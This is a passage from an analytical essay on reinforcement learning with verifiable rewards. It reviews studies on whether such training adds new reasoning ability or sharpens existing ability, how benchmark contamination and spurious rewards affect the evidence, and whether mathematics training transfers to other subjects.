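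Part of his analysis can be restated in terms of checking. When a model looks for a counterexample, it can sometimes test each candidate and learn at once if it fails. For example, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed, was hard to find but quick to check, according to Schneier (2026) in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*. With a long proof, it may not be clear whether the approach works until the last step is in place. So even when the final solutions to two problems are equally easy to check, a model may be able to detect a wrong idea much sooner in one than in the other. This contrast doesn't always hold, because some of the objects that models found need a long proof to show that they have the required property.

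OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result fits Gowers's account well, since it is an example found by a very large search. The Riemann hypothesis fits less well, since it is a theorem about infinitely many zeros. Yudkowsky argues, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that people could earlier suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but that the Riemann hypothesis had been named in advance. That is a good reply, though Alpöge steered the work, so some of the instinct for what to try may have been his. Gowers would be convinced by a proof whose method was as new and surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem in combinatorics, but nobody can apply that test to the Riemann proof until people understand it.

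Some mathematical work has no quick check. Patel's example is group theory, the study of symmetry. Joseph-Louis Lagrange suspected in the 18th century that symmetry was the key to solving polynomial equations, but he had not solved a problem that showed it. Academics rejected Évariste Galois's papers on the subject. Mathematicians took about a century from Lagrange's first steps to develop the ideas into a theory they recognised as important, and uses in particle physics came later still. A reward for proving theorems would not have favoured Galois's work over Niels Henrik Abel's earlier proof, which had already settled the main question.

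Fast, reliable checking explains why developers could train models on mathematics at a scale that laboratory science doesn't allow. It also explains why there was so little reported progress in inventing definitions and conjectures. It doesn't explain why Q stayed difficult, why models succeeded at geometry before combinatorics, or why most of Erdős's problems were still open in September 2026. Those differences seem to depend more on the base model's pretraining data and how well trial and error suited the problem. If most of the ideas came from that data, RLVR may mainly have trained models to use what they had learned in pretraining.

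## Does the training add ability or bring out what the model already had?

Since early 2025, researchers have argued about whether RLVR builds new skills or only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write, which they call "sharpening". They have mostly studied this in small models that anyone can download. If RLVR only sharpens, pretraining limits what a model can achieve, and good checks alone won't bring much progress in a subject with little written material. A reliable verifier could take a model well beyond the texts it learned from if RLVR does build new skills.

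### Pass@k

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average pass@k of its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 gives full credit for a problem even if 255 of the model's 256 attempts fail, so researchers use it to estimate which problems a model can solve at all.

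Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Take a test with two problems, A and B:

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21% | 57% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 50% | 51% |

The trained model is more than twice as accurate when asked a question once. But its correct solutions to B are 200 times rarer, and even 256 attempts will probably not produce one. This can happen because the model uses the same internal numbers for every problem. If a habit that works on A is a bad way to start B, reinforcing it after each success on A makes a correct attempt at B less likely.

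### Base models catch up

The dispute took shape when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with the base models they were trained from. Most of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

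The base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could. In a test of only two problems, Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they resembled the solutions it was already most likely to write. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, and six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

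Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised the results at every number of attempts. So a model with 7 billion parameters could gain abilities that RLVR had not given it.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for current RLVR. Their evidence is good for the models they tested, but those were small and some were trained only briefly. One of the programming models was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would produce models that surpass the base model.

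### Right answers from wrong reasoning

High values of *k* also reward guessing. Random guessing among the AIME's 1,000 possible answers has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly at random, but a base model could clearly get a respectable pass@1024 on this exam without solving many of the problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) excluded lucky answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by counting an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every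 number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was no gain on Minerva.

The weak point is the grader, an 8-billion-parameter language model that read each solution several times. Accepting bad reasoning would mostly have helped the base model, which had more lucky answers, but rejecting sound reasoning because the base model wrote untidily could have created part of the gap. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some cases where the base model had right answers but no accepted reasoning, and they agreed with the grader. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and on the hardest AIME 2024 problems they found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six, but these are too few cases to settle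 the question.

Guessing can't explain the whole disagreement, because the results also conflict in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works. Wen and colleagues found that one RLVR model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, kept a higher pass@k than its starting model on most versions of the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark with other models, so the training recipe seems to matter.

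### Problems gained and lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine the training recipe in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that most RLVR updates can't raise pass@256 even in principle. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a group of eight attempts, and its real success rate is also one in eight. Its pass@256 on that problem is already 100% to more than ten decimal places. Further training on the problem can make the model succeed more consistently, but it also makes the model rely on fewer ways of writing a solution.

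They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems in 20 passes. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. They then designed a training variant that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model usually solves.

| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
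| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Variant | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. The variant gives each failed attempt a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average, which makes those attempts less likely and leaves more probability for other answers.

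The AIME has 30 problems, so at its best the variant solved 19 instead of 16. On the study's other three benchmarks, it only roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts. This is decent evidence that developers can avoid the loss of range, but weaker evidence that RLVR extends it.

Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number of other problems. They interpret the newly solved problems as new ability hidden by the losses. The base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, though, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

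According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* (2025) argues that long training runs can enable a model to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Chen and colleagues found that late training did harm, but their model saw the same few thousand mathematics problems 20 times. A long run on varied problems may have a different effect because it keeps supplying problems that the model can't yet solve.

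Two other papers from June 2026 report gains both when a model gets one attempt and when it gets many. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems near the edge of a model's range, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Since the new reasoning came from a teacher, the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation and doesn't show that a verifier alone would have been enough.

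In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first fine-tuned on solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning only sharpened it, raising pass@1 but not pass@32. The paper's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, leaving little to discover. That may be part of the reason, but Yue and colleagues also started from base models in mathematics and still saw sharpening, and many of their base models overtook the trained versions only after more than 32 attempts.

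### New procedures in an artificial language

With ordinary models, nobody can search the pretraining data well enough to be sure that a method is new. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each rule replaces a letter with a short string or turns the string back into the letter. The model had to reduce a long string to one letter, and it received a reward of 1 only if the format and the final letter were right.

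Suppose the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". The model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During pretraining it saw only single steps like these, but during RLVR it began to combine the two into the valid shortcut "bae" → "a". It also learned to carry out independent steps at the same time.

These shortcuts mattered because the model could write only 256 tokens, and the harder problems needed more single steps than would fit. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RLVR, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The combined steps became more common than single ones only after about 12,500 training iterations. Someone who stopped the run early would have seen the model improve at what it already did, and might have concluded that RLVR only sharpens existing abilities.

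With supervised training on its own successful attempts, the model improved faster at first and then stalled. It learned to copy everything in those attempts, including invalid shortcuts that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, where invalid shortcuts were more common, so the model learned to avoid them.

This is the clearest published case of RLVR adding something the model had not learned in pretraining, but the addition is modest. The pretrained model had already learned every rule, and with a longer limit it might have solved the hard problems one step at a time. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, when it simplified logic circuits.

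Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the base model. If the model sometimes writes a full solution, RLVR makes that solution more likely. If the model can carry out each part but can't put the parts together, training has to teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the parts, it has to acquire them before RLVR can do much. Qu tested the idea only on artificial tasks with three small models, but it would explain why careful experiments disagree. Most of the mathematics benchmarks used by Yue and colleagues fit the first case, since the base models could already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, while the artificial language fits the second.

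*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the models' internals instead of counting successes. It finds that RLVR changed the probabilities of the final output but not the internal patterns associated with arithmetic mistakes. This supports the view that, in arithmetic, RLVR brings out ability the model already had. The finding is also compatible with the model learning new combinations, since it could join old steps in a new order without changing how it represents each sum.

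### Rewards at random

The oddest evidence for sharpening comes from training with rewards unrelated to the answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual check with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
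| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model that improved with it must have had the ability already. Llama and OLMo models, however, gained little from the random reward or got worse.

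Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to Qwen's tendency to write Python code in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, and 60.9% of these were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90% contained code. But if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, an increase from 65% to 90% would have raised the score by only about 8 points, and writing code every time would have raised it by less than 12. Training with the random reward raised the score by 21 points, so something else must have improved as well.

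Part of the rest probably comes from how the model presents its answers. Chen and colleagues tested the same untrained model on the same benchmark but accepted a correct answer in any box. They measured 64.5%, which is 15 points higher. Their prompts and sampling settings may also have differed, but a model can evidently gain a lot on this test by learning to present its answers properly.

The later version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that random rewards can favour some habits over others because of the clipping in GRPO. Without clipping, their pushes up and down should cancel out. Clipping usually limits the relative increase in a token's probability to 20%. This holds back unlikely tokens, but a token at 90% never reaches the limit, because that would take a probability of 108%. Random rewards could therefore favour what the model already does most. Nathan Lambert, who worked on this part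 of the paper, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that runs without clipping supported the explanation.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer the simpler explanation that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the cut-off problems correctly. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems.

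Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance, taking it past their estimate of the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. The original results show a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

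Contamination may not be the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have found it only in test sets such as MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable verifiers, reports evidence that the clipping effect is too small for a model to learn from and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve, and it considers the cause unresolved. Wrong labels can do harm, though. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on wrong answers of the kind it already tended to give earned far more reward than one trained on clean data, but its accuracy fell.

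The random-reward experiments are a strong reason to distrust small gains by Qwen models on old benchmarks, and much of the open research on RLVR consists of such results. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for a 2026 conference recommends random rewards as a routine control for this reason. The experiments give much less reason to doubt R1-Zero's far larger gain on the AIME, since the finished R1 did almost as well on an exam it couldn't have seen.

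### The research results of 2026

The open problems that AI solved in 2026 do not settle whether training adds ability. Nobody had published solutions for a model to memorise, but a new proof can consist of familiar steps in a new order, and sharpening can greatly raise the chance of getting through a long sequence of steps. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the model has a 50% chance of choosing a workable step each time. It will complete the proof about once in 10^30 attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the chance to 95%, it will complete the proof about once in 170 attempts.

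The base model could produce every step, yet no computer could have sampled the whole proof from it. Whether training added the ability therefore depends on whether we mean the ability to produce each step or the whole proof. The numbers are only an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and a model can correct itself. But they show why we can infer little about research from a limit measured with 256 attempts at short problems. Yue and colleagues concede a related point, that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution.

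Sharpening alone could therefore explain even the Riemann proof, if pretraining had supplied the steps. Because mathematicians have written down so many steps, the dispute matters less for mathematics than for subjects like the database language Q, where the model had seen too little to learn them.

It is harder to say how much RLVR contributed to the 2026 results. OpenAI has said it used reinforcement learning for both o1 and its 2025 olympiad model, but it did not publish the details of o1's training. The figures reported for the Navier–Stokes proof cover how OpenAI used its model, and Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof covers his work with Claude. Neither describes the model's training. Both models were internal versions, so outsiders can't compare either with its base model. Crediting RLVR with these proofs is partly an inference from open models such as R1 and from what the companies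 have said about earlier systems.

The scale of the training probably differs too. In Interconnects, Lambert guesses that 1 to 3% of o1's total training compute was used after pretraining, and 10 to 30% of o3's, while university experiments use far less. He accepts that bringing out existing behaviour explains most results before o3, but he expects larger runs to teach new behaviour. He quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who points out that reinforcement learning taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a Go program can try any legal move from the start, while a language model has to find a useful argument among an immense number of possible texts.

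R1-Zero gives the best public breakdown of the three contributions, at least for competition problems. It scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 with pretraining alone, 77.9% after RLVR, and 86.7% with a vote among 16 answers. The 77.9% includes some benefit from extra computation during solving, because RLVR had taught the model to write much longer attempts. The effects of RLVR and extra computation can't be fully separated, since a base model that hasn't learned to use a long attempt gains little from being allowed one.

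Computation at the time of solving probably matters much more in research. The 10,000 copies that spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem did about as much work as one copy could do in 100 years. Formal proof also makes it more useful to try a problem many times. On an ordinary problem with no answer key, a model that is right once in 256 attempts is no help, because nobody knows which attempt to believe. Lean can identify the correct one, so a model with a high pass@256 is likely to produce a verified proof within 256 attempts. In such cases sharpening mainly saves computation. For instance, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to two.

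A company could test how much RLVR contributed to one of these proofs by giving the underlying base model the same problem, computing power and Lean checker. If the base model also found a proof, pretraining and search would account for most of the result. If it failed, that would show the later training was necessary, but developers would still have to vary that training to learn how much of the effect came from RLVR.

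## Does training on mathematics make a model better at other subjects?

Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on another. A model that is good at mathematics may also be good at other subjects without transfer. Its developers may have used RLVR on those subjects' own problems, with a suitable check, or the model may be large and trained on many subjects. The best models now correctly answer slightly more than half of Humanity's Last Exam, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (October 2026), whereas o3-mini answered 13% of the exam's text questions in early 2025. Mathematics scores rose over the same period, but that doesn't show that one improvement caused the other.

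Researchers isolate transfer by training a model on mathematics alone and testing it on other subjects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Domains Interact* with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters. They also trained separate copies on science questions, logic problems and assorted puzzles, using GRPO and 5,000 problems each time.

| Test | Before mathematics training | After mathematics training | After training on the test's own subject |
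| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 11% | 20% | 37% |
| Logic | 21% | 30% | 98% |
| Assorted puzzles | 2% | 6% | 29% |

The logic problems are about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. RLVR worked extremely well when the model was trained on these problems, but training on mathematics helped only a little with them. So RLVR can suit a subject even when mathematical skill doesn't carry over to it.

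### Training on mathematics alone

An earlier experiment found much more transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and the other by imitation (supervised fine-tuning on correct worked solutions from a larger model).

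| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
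| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation lowered six of the eight scores outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects, but transfer was usually better in models trained with reinforcement learning.

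They suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. When they asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning wrote only 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The copy trained by imitation wrote 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which don't belong in a short email, though they are useful in a hard proof.

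The gains from reinforcement learning were still very uneven. Planning accounted for about two-thirds of the combined improvement in science, programming, planning and medicine. Scores rose by less than three points on medical questions and by less than one point on instruction-following.

### Better reasoning or better-presented answers?

A jump in planning from 10.7 to 65.4 after practice on problems such as algebra is suspiciously large. As with Qwen's gains on MATH-500, part of it may come from learning to format answers so the grading program can read them. A model can learn that from practice in any subject.

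Yang and colleagues' model scored 11% on GPQA, a set of science questions, before training on mathematics and 20% after. Each question has four options, so blind guessing should score about 25%. Both scores were lower than that, probably because many of the model's answers were missing or unreadable.

*Where and What to Reward?* tested the same base model on GPQA's Diamond set with different prompts and settings. The model scored 43.4% both before and after RLVR on 5,000 mathematics problems. Mathematics training therefore added nine points in science when the model's starting score was far below its ability, but none when that score was closer to its ability. The two studies also used different training problems and algorithms, but presentation is the simplest explanation for most of the difference.

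Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, report a similar case with Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its average on twelve general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, which mostly offers ten options per question, the score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. The base model's score was no better than chance, and mathematics problems could hardly have taught it the knowledge the test requires. A copy trained by imitation scored 1.1%, far below chance, so it must mostly have failed to answer in the expected form. Some of the apparent transfer and some of the apparent forgetting in these studies are therefore doubtful.

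Programming benefits more consistently. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 58.5% to 82.9%. But training on chat requests instead raised it to 82.3%, so the improvement may not be specific to mathematics.

Training on mathematics also improved the model's chat replies, though much less than training on chat did. A language model used as a judge preferred its replies to a reference model's 4.3% of the time before training, 29.9% after RLVR on mathematics, and 61.2% after training on chat requests with a reward model.

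### Where performance fell

Presentation should matter less for a model that has already learned to reason at length. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took such a model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from R1's solutions, and trained it with GRPO on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and fell by an average of 1.8 points in the other subjects. It improved at programming but did worse on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and checking facts against tables.

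With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting model, scores rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in the other subjects. Hu and colleagues stress that mathematics improved by about five points relative to the other subjects in both cases. But whether the other subjects got slightly better or slightly worse matters a good deal to someone using the model for legal work.

They explain the pattern by the kind of reasoning each subject needs. Mathematics and programming both proceed by definite steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. That is plausible, but a copy they trained on 40,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics and programming also got worse on the law, finance and medicine tests. Practice on questions of that general kind didn't help either, so the failure of mathematics to help may have more to do with the tests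 or the training than with mathematics itself.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Changes in those other subjects ranged from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 24, and the models differed in almost everything else about their training.

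Training on mathematics can also undo earlier training. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained it on mathematics first, its science score ended at 40.8%, slightly higher than with science alone. A developer who adds mathematics training to a finished model therefore risks weakening abilities that the same problems might have improved if used earlier.

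### The same training, different models

Training on mathematics can make a model better or worse at other subjects, depending on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

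Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy for solving a problem. In their simplified mathematical model, a strategy's share of attempts on a new task changes as follows:

new share ∝ old share × (growth of the strategy's share on the training problem)^*c*

Here *c* measures how similar the new task and the training problem look to the model. With several training problems, the growth factors multiply. Suppose training on one problem raises the use of algebra from 50% to 90% and cuts the use of exhaustive search from 50% to 10%, giving growth factors of 1.8 and 0.2. On a new task with *c* = 0.5, where the model previously chose algebra 40% of the time and search 60%, the formula gives 67% algebra and 33% search.

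The model has become much better at the new task if only algebra works on it, but much worse if only search works, even though it has lost no knowledge. A task can look like a mathematics problem but need a different approach, so similarity between tasks is not enough for transfer.

Solutions written by the Qwen model fit this account. A language model sorted the Qwen model's attempts at 240 questions by strategy and found an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. In 12.7% of cases, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or the base model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

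The starting models also differed in their earlier training. Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been trained as an assistant and Qwen3-14B-Base had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning to present answers. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in results comes from that and how much from strategies. Repeating the experiment with an assistant version of Qwen would help.

### Does it have to be reinforcement learning?

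The contrast that Huan and colleagues found fits the claim in the title of an earlier 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, that models trained by imitation memorise while those trained by reinforcement learning generalise. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites further support from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning made models forget less than imitation did when both methods reached equal performance on the new task.

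But the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation gives imitation less to learn from. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while the model trained by imitation at first saw one correct solution to each. Giving that model about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, nearly closed the gap on the general tests. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts closed it, perhaps because many of them contain sound steps.

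Imitation even did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the examples came from the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. This recipe still needs reinforcement learning to produce most of the examples, but the result suggests that the range of solutions a model learns from matters for transfer, and that the reward itself may matter less. Hou and colleagues found that larger sets of solutions included more of the rarely used methods, which helped on other subjects.

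The length of training matters too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that training a model to imitate long solutions first lowers its performance in other subjects and later raises it, so researchers who stop early can mistake a temporary dip for a permanent loss. The models' safety also got worse as their reasoning improved, which reasoning scores alone would not have shown.

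### Protein folding

Training on other subjects, such as biology, could also make a model better at subjects it wasn't trained on. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists have recorded the shapes of many proteins precisely. A program can use these records to work out the answers to thousands of questions, such as whether two distant parts of the chain touch.

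In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 12 questions from each of 1,000 proteins. They also trained the model to represent the proteins' shapes. This was supervised training with known answers, so it isn't evidence about RLVR, but the answers were as easy to check as those in mathematics.

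The model's average on ten benchmarks that had no protein-folding questions rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. The largest gains were about 7 points on hard questions about networks of connected points and 6 on spatial puzzles with images. Scores on two tests of chemistry and laboratory work rose by less than one point each.

This experiment has better controls than most. Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the model on questions in the same format with different answers. Training on answers computed from random shapes raised the average score by 0.9 points, while training on copying supplied answers or on mismatched answers barely changed it. Learning the format therefore can't explain most of the gain. Results on single benchmarks are less reliable, since training on mismatched answers raised the score on a set of university science problems by 2.5 points, while the full protein training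 raised it by only 1.0.

The training produced a gain of three points on ten benchmarks, one of which the researchers built themselves. The Economist calls the work preliminary, but its statement that the training appears to make models "better at everything else, too" is too generous for that result. Training on the protein questions also raised the average of Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT by only 0.07 points. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their model learned to reason better or to use its existing abilities more reliably.

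### What the AI companies expect

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck values mathematics partly because long proofs force a model to find its own errors, a skill he expects to carry over to other subjects. He hopes to bring it to fields such as biology and materials science. He compares this to teaching mathematics to students who will never write proofs but who learn to think logically.

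None of the experiments described here directly measured how well models catch errors in other subjects. R1-Zero did check its own work more as it trained, which makes Bubeck's idea reasonable. But a model can often find a mathematical mistake by working through the argument again, because the mistake usually contradicts something else on the page. Rereading won't expose a false claim about a drug's side effects if the claim is consistent with everything around it.

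Researchers could test this directly by planting logical and factual errors in biology papers, then comparing how many of each a model finds before and after training on mathematics. If Bubeck is right, the trained model should at least find more of the logical errors. That would be valuable even if it still missed the same factual errors.

Bubeck also says that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics, so progress in other sciences should follow. This claim is about the methods, so it could hold even if mathematical skill doesn't transfer to other subjects. The logic results of Yang and colleagues support it for subjects where answers can be checked reliably.

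Mark Chen, also of OpenAI, expects a model designed to handle every task to beat specialised models at each one, The Economist reports. He cites the "bitter lesson" described by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed that systems for chess, speech recognition and other tasks improved once researchers stopped dictating their approach.

Some small-scale evidence supports Chen's view. When Yang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, science and logic together, it scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic. Three models that each trained on one of these subjects scored 83%, 38% and 88%. The general model roughly matched the specialists, but it had practised all three subjects, so its success doesn't suggest that a model trained mainly on mathematics would become good at the others. Google DeepMind, on the other hand, has had great success with specialised models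 such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, although its recent "co-scientist" is a general system built on Gemini.

The Economist also reports the opposite worry, that work on mathematical and scientific problems could make AI more "jagged", meaning superhuman in some subjects but prone to laughable errors in others. One person inside an AI company called it an "existential" question whether models with extreme scientific ability will become generally competent.

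Training on mathematics alone seems to make a model's abilities more uneven, even if none of them gets worse. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score by 26 points and the medical score by less than three. The mathematics score had been about 10 points below the medical score and ended about 14 points above it, so the gap grew slightly. Hu and colleagues found that the lead of mathematics over other subjects grew as training continued, then levelled off.

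AI companies train their best models on many subjects, and outsiders can't repeat that training without the mathematics to see what changes. The controlled experiments described here used models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and usually fewer than 50,000 problems. They may understate transfer in frontier models, because habits such as careful self-checking may need much longer training to form. But some of the measured transfer may come from learning to put answers in a readable form, which frontier models already do. Hu and colleagues found that larger models transferred no better than smaller ones, but the largest they tested had 32 billion parameters.

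The small experiments are therefore weak evidence against Bubeck's and Chen's expectations for frontier models, but the companies have published little evidence to support those expectations. For now, it seems safer to expect a model to improve at a subject when it can practise that subject. Direct practice helped more than mathematics training on science questions, logic, puzzles and conversation. The exception was the law, finance and medicine tests, where neither kind of training helped the small model that had learned from R1.

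## How well do models do research that no cheap check can judge?

Mathematics differs from biology and law in many ways, so comparing whole subjects can't show how much of AI's lead in mathematics comes from being able to check answers. A more informative comparison is within one subject, between work that a program can score and work that only an expert can judge. AI research offers the closest comparison because in 2026 two groups gave these two kinds of work to the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

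### AI research with a score

A program can measure some AI research directly. Anthropic gives its models code for training an AI model and asks them to make it run faster. According to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the models made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI research as a whole speeds up by less, because running such code is only part of the work. If it took up half of a project's time, a 52-fold speed-up would make the whole project just under twice as fast.

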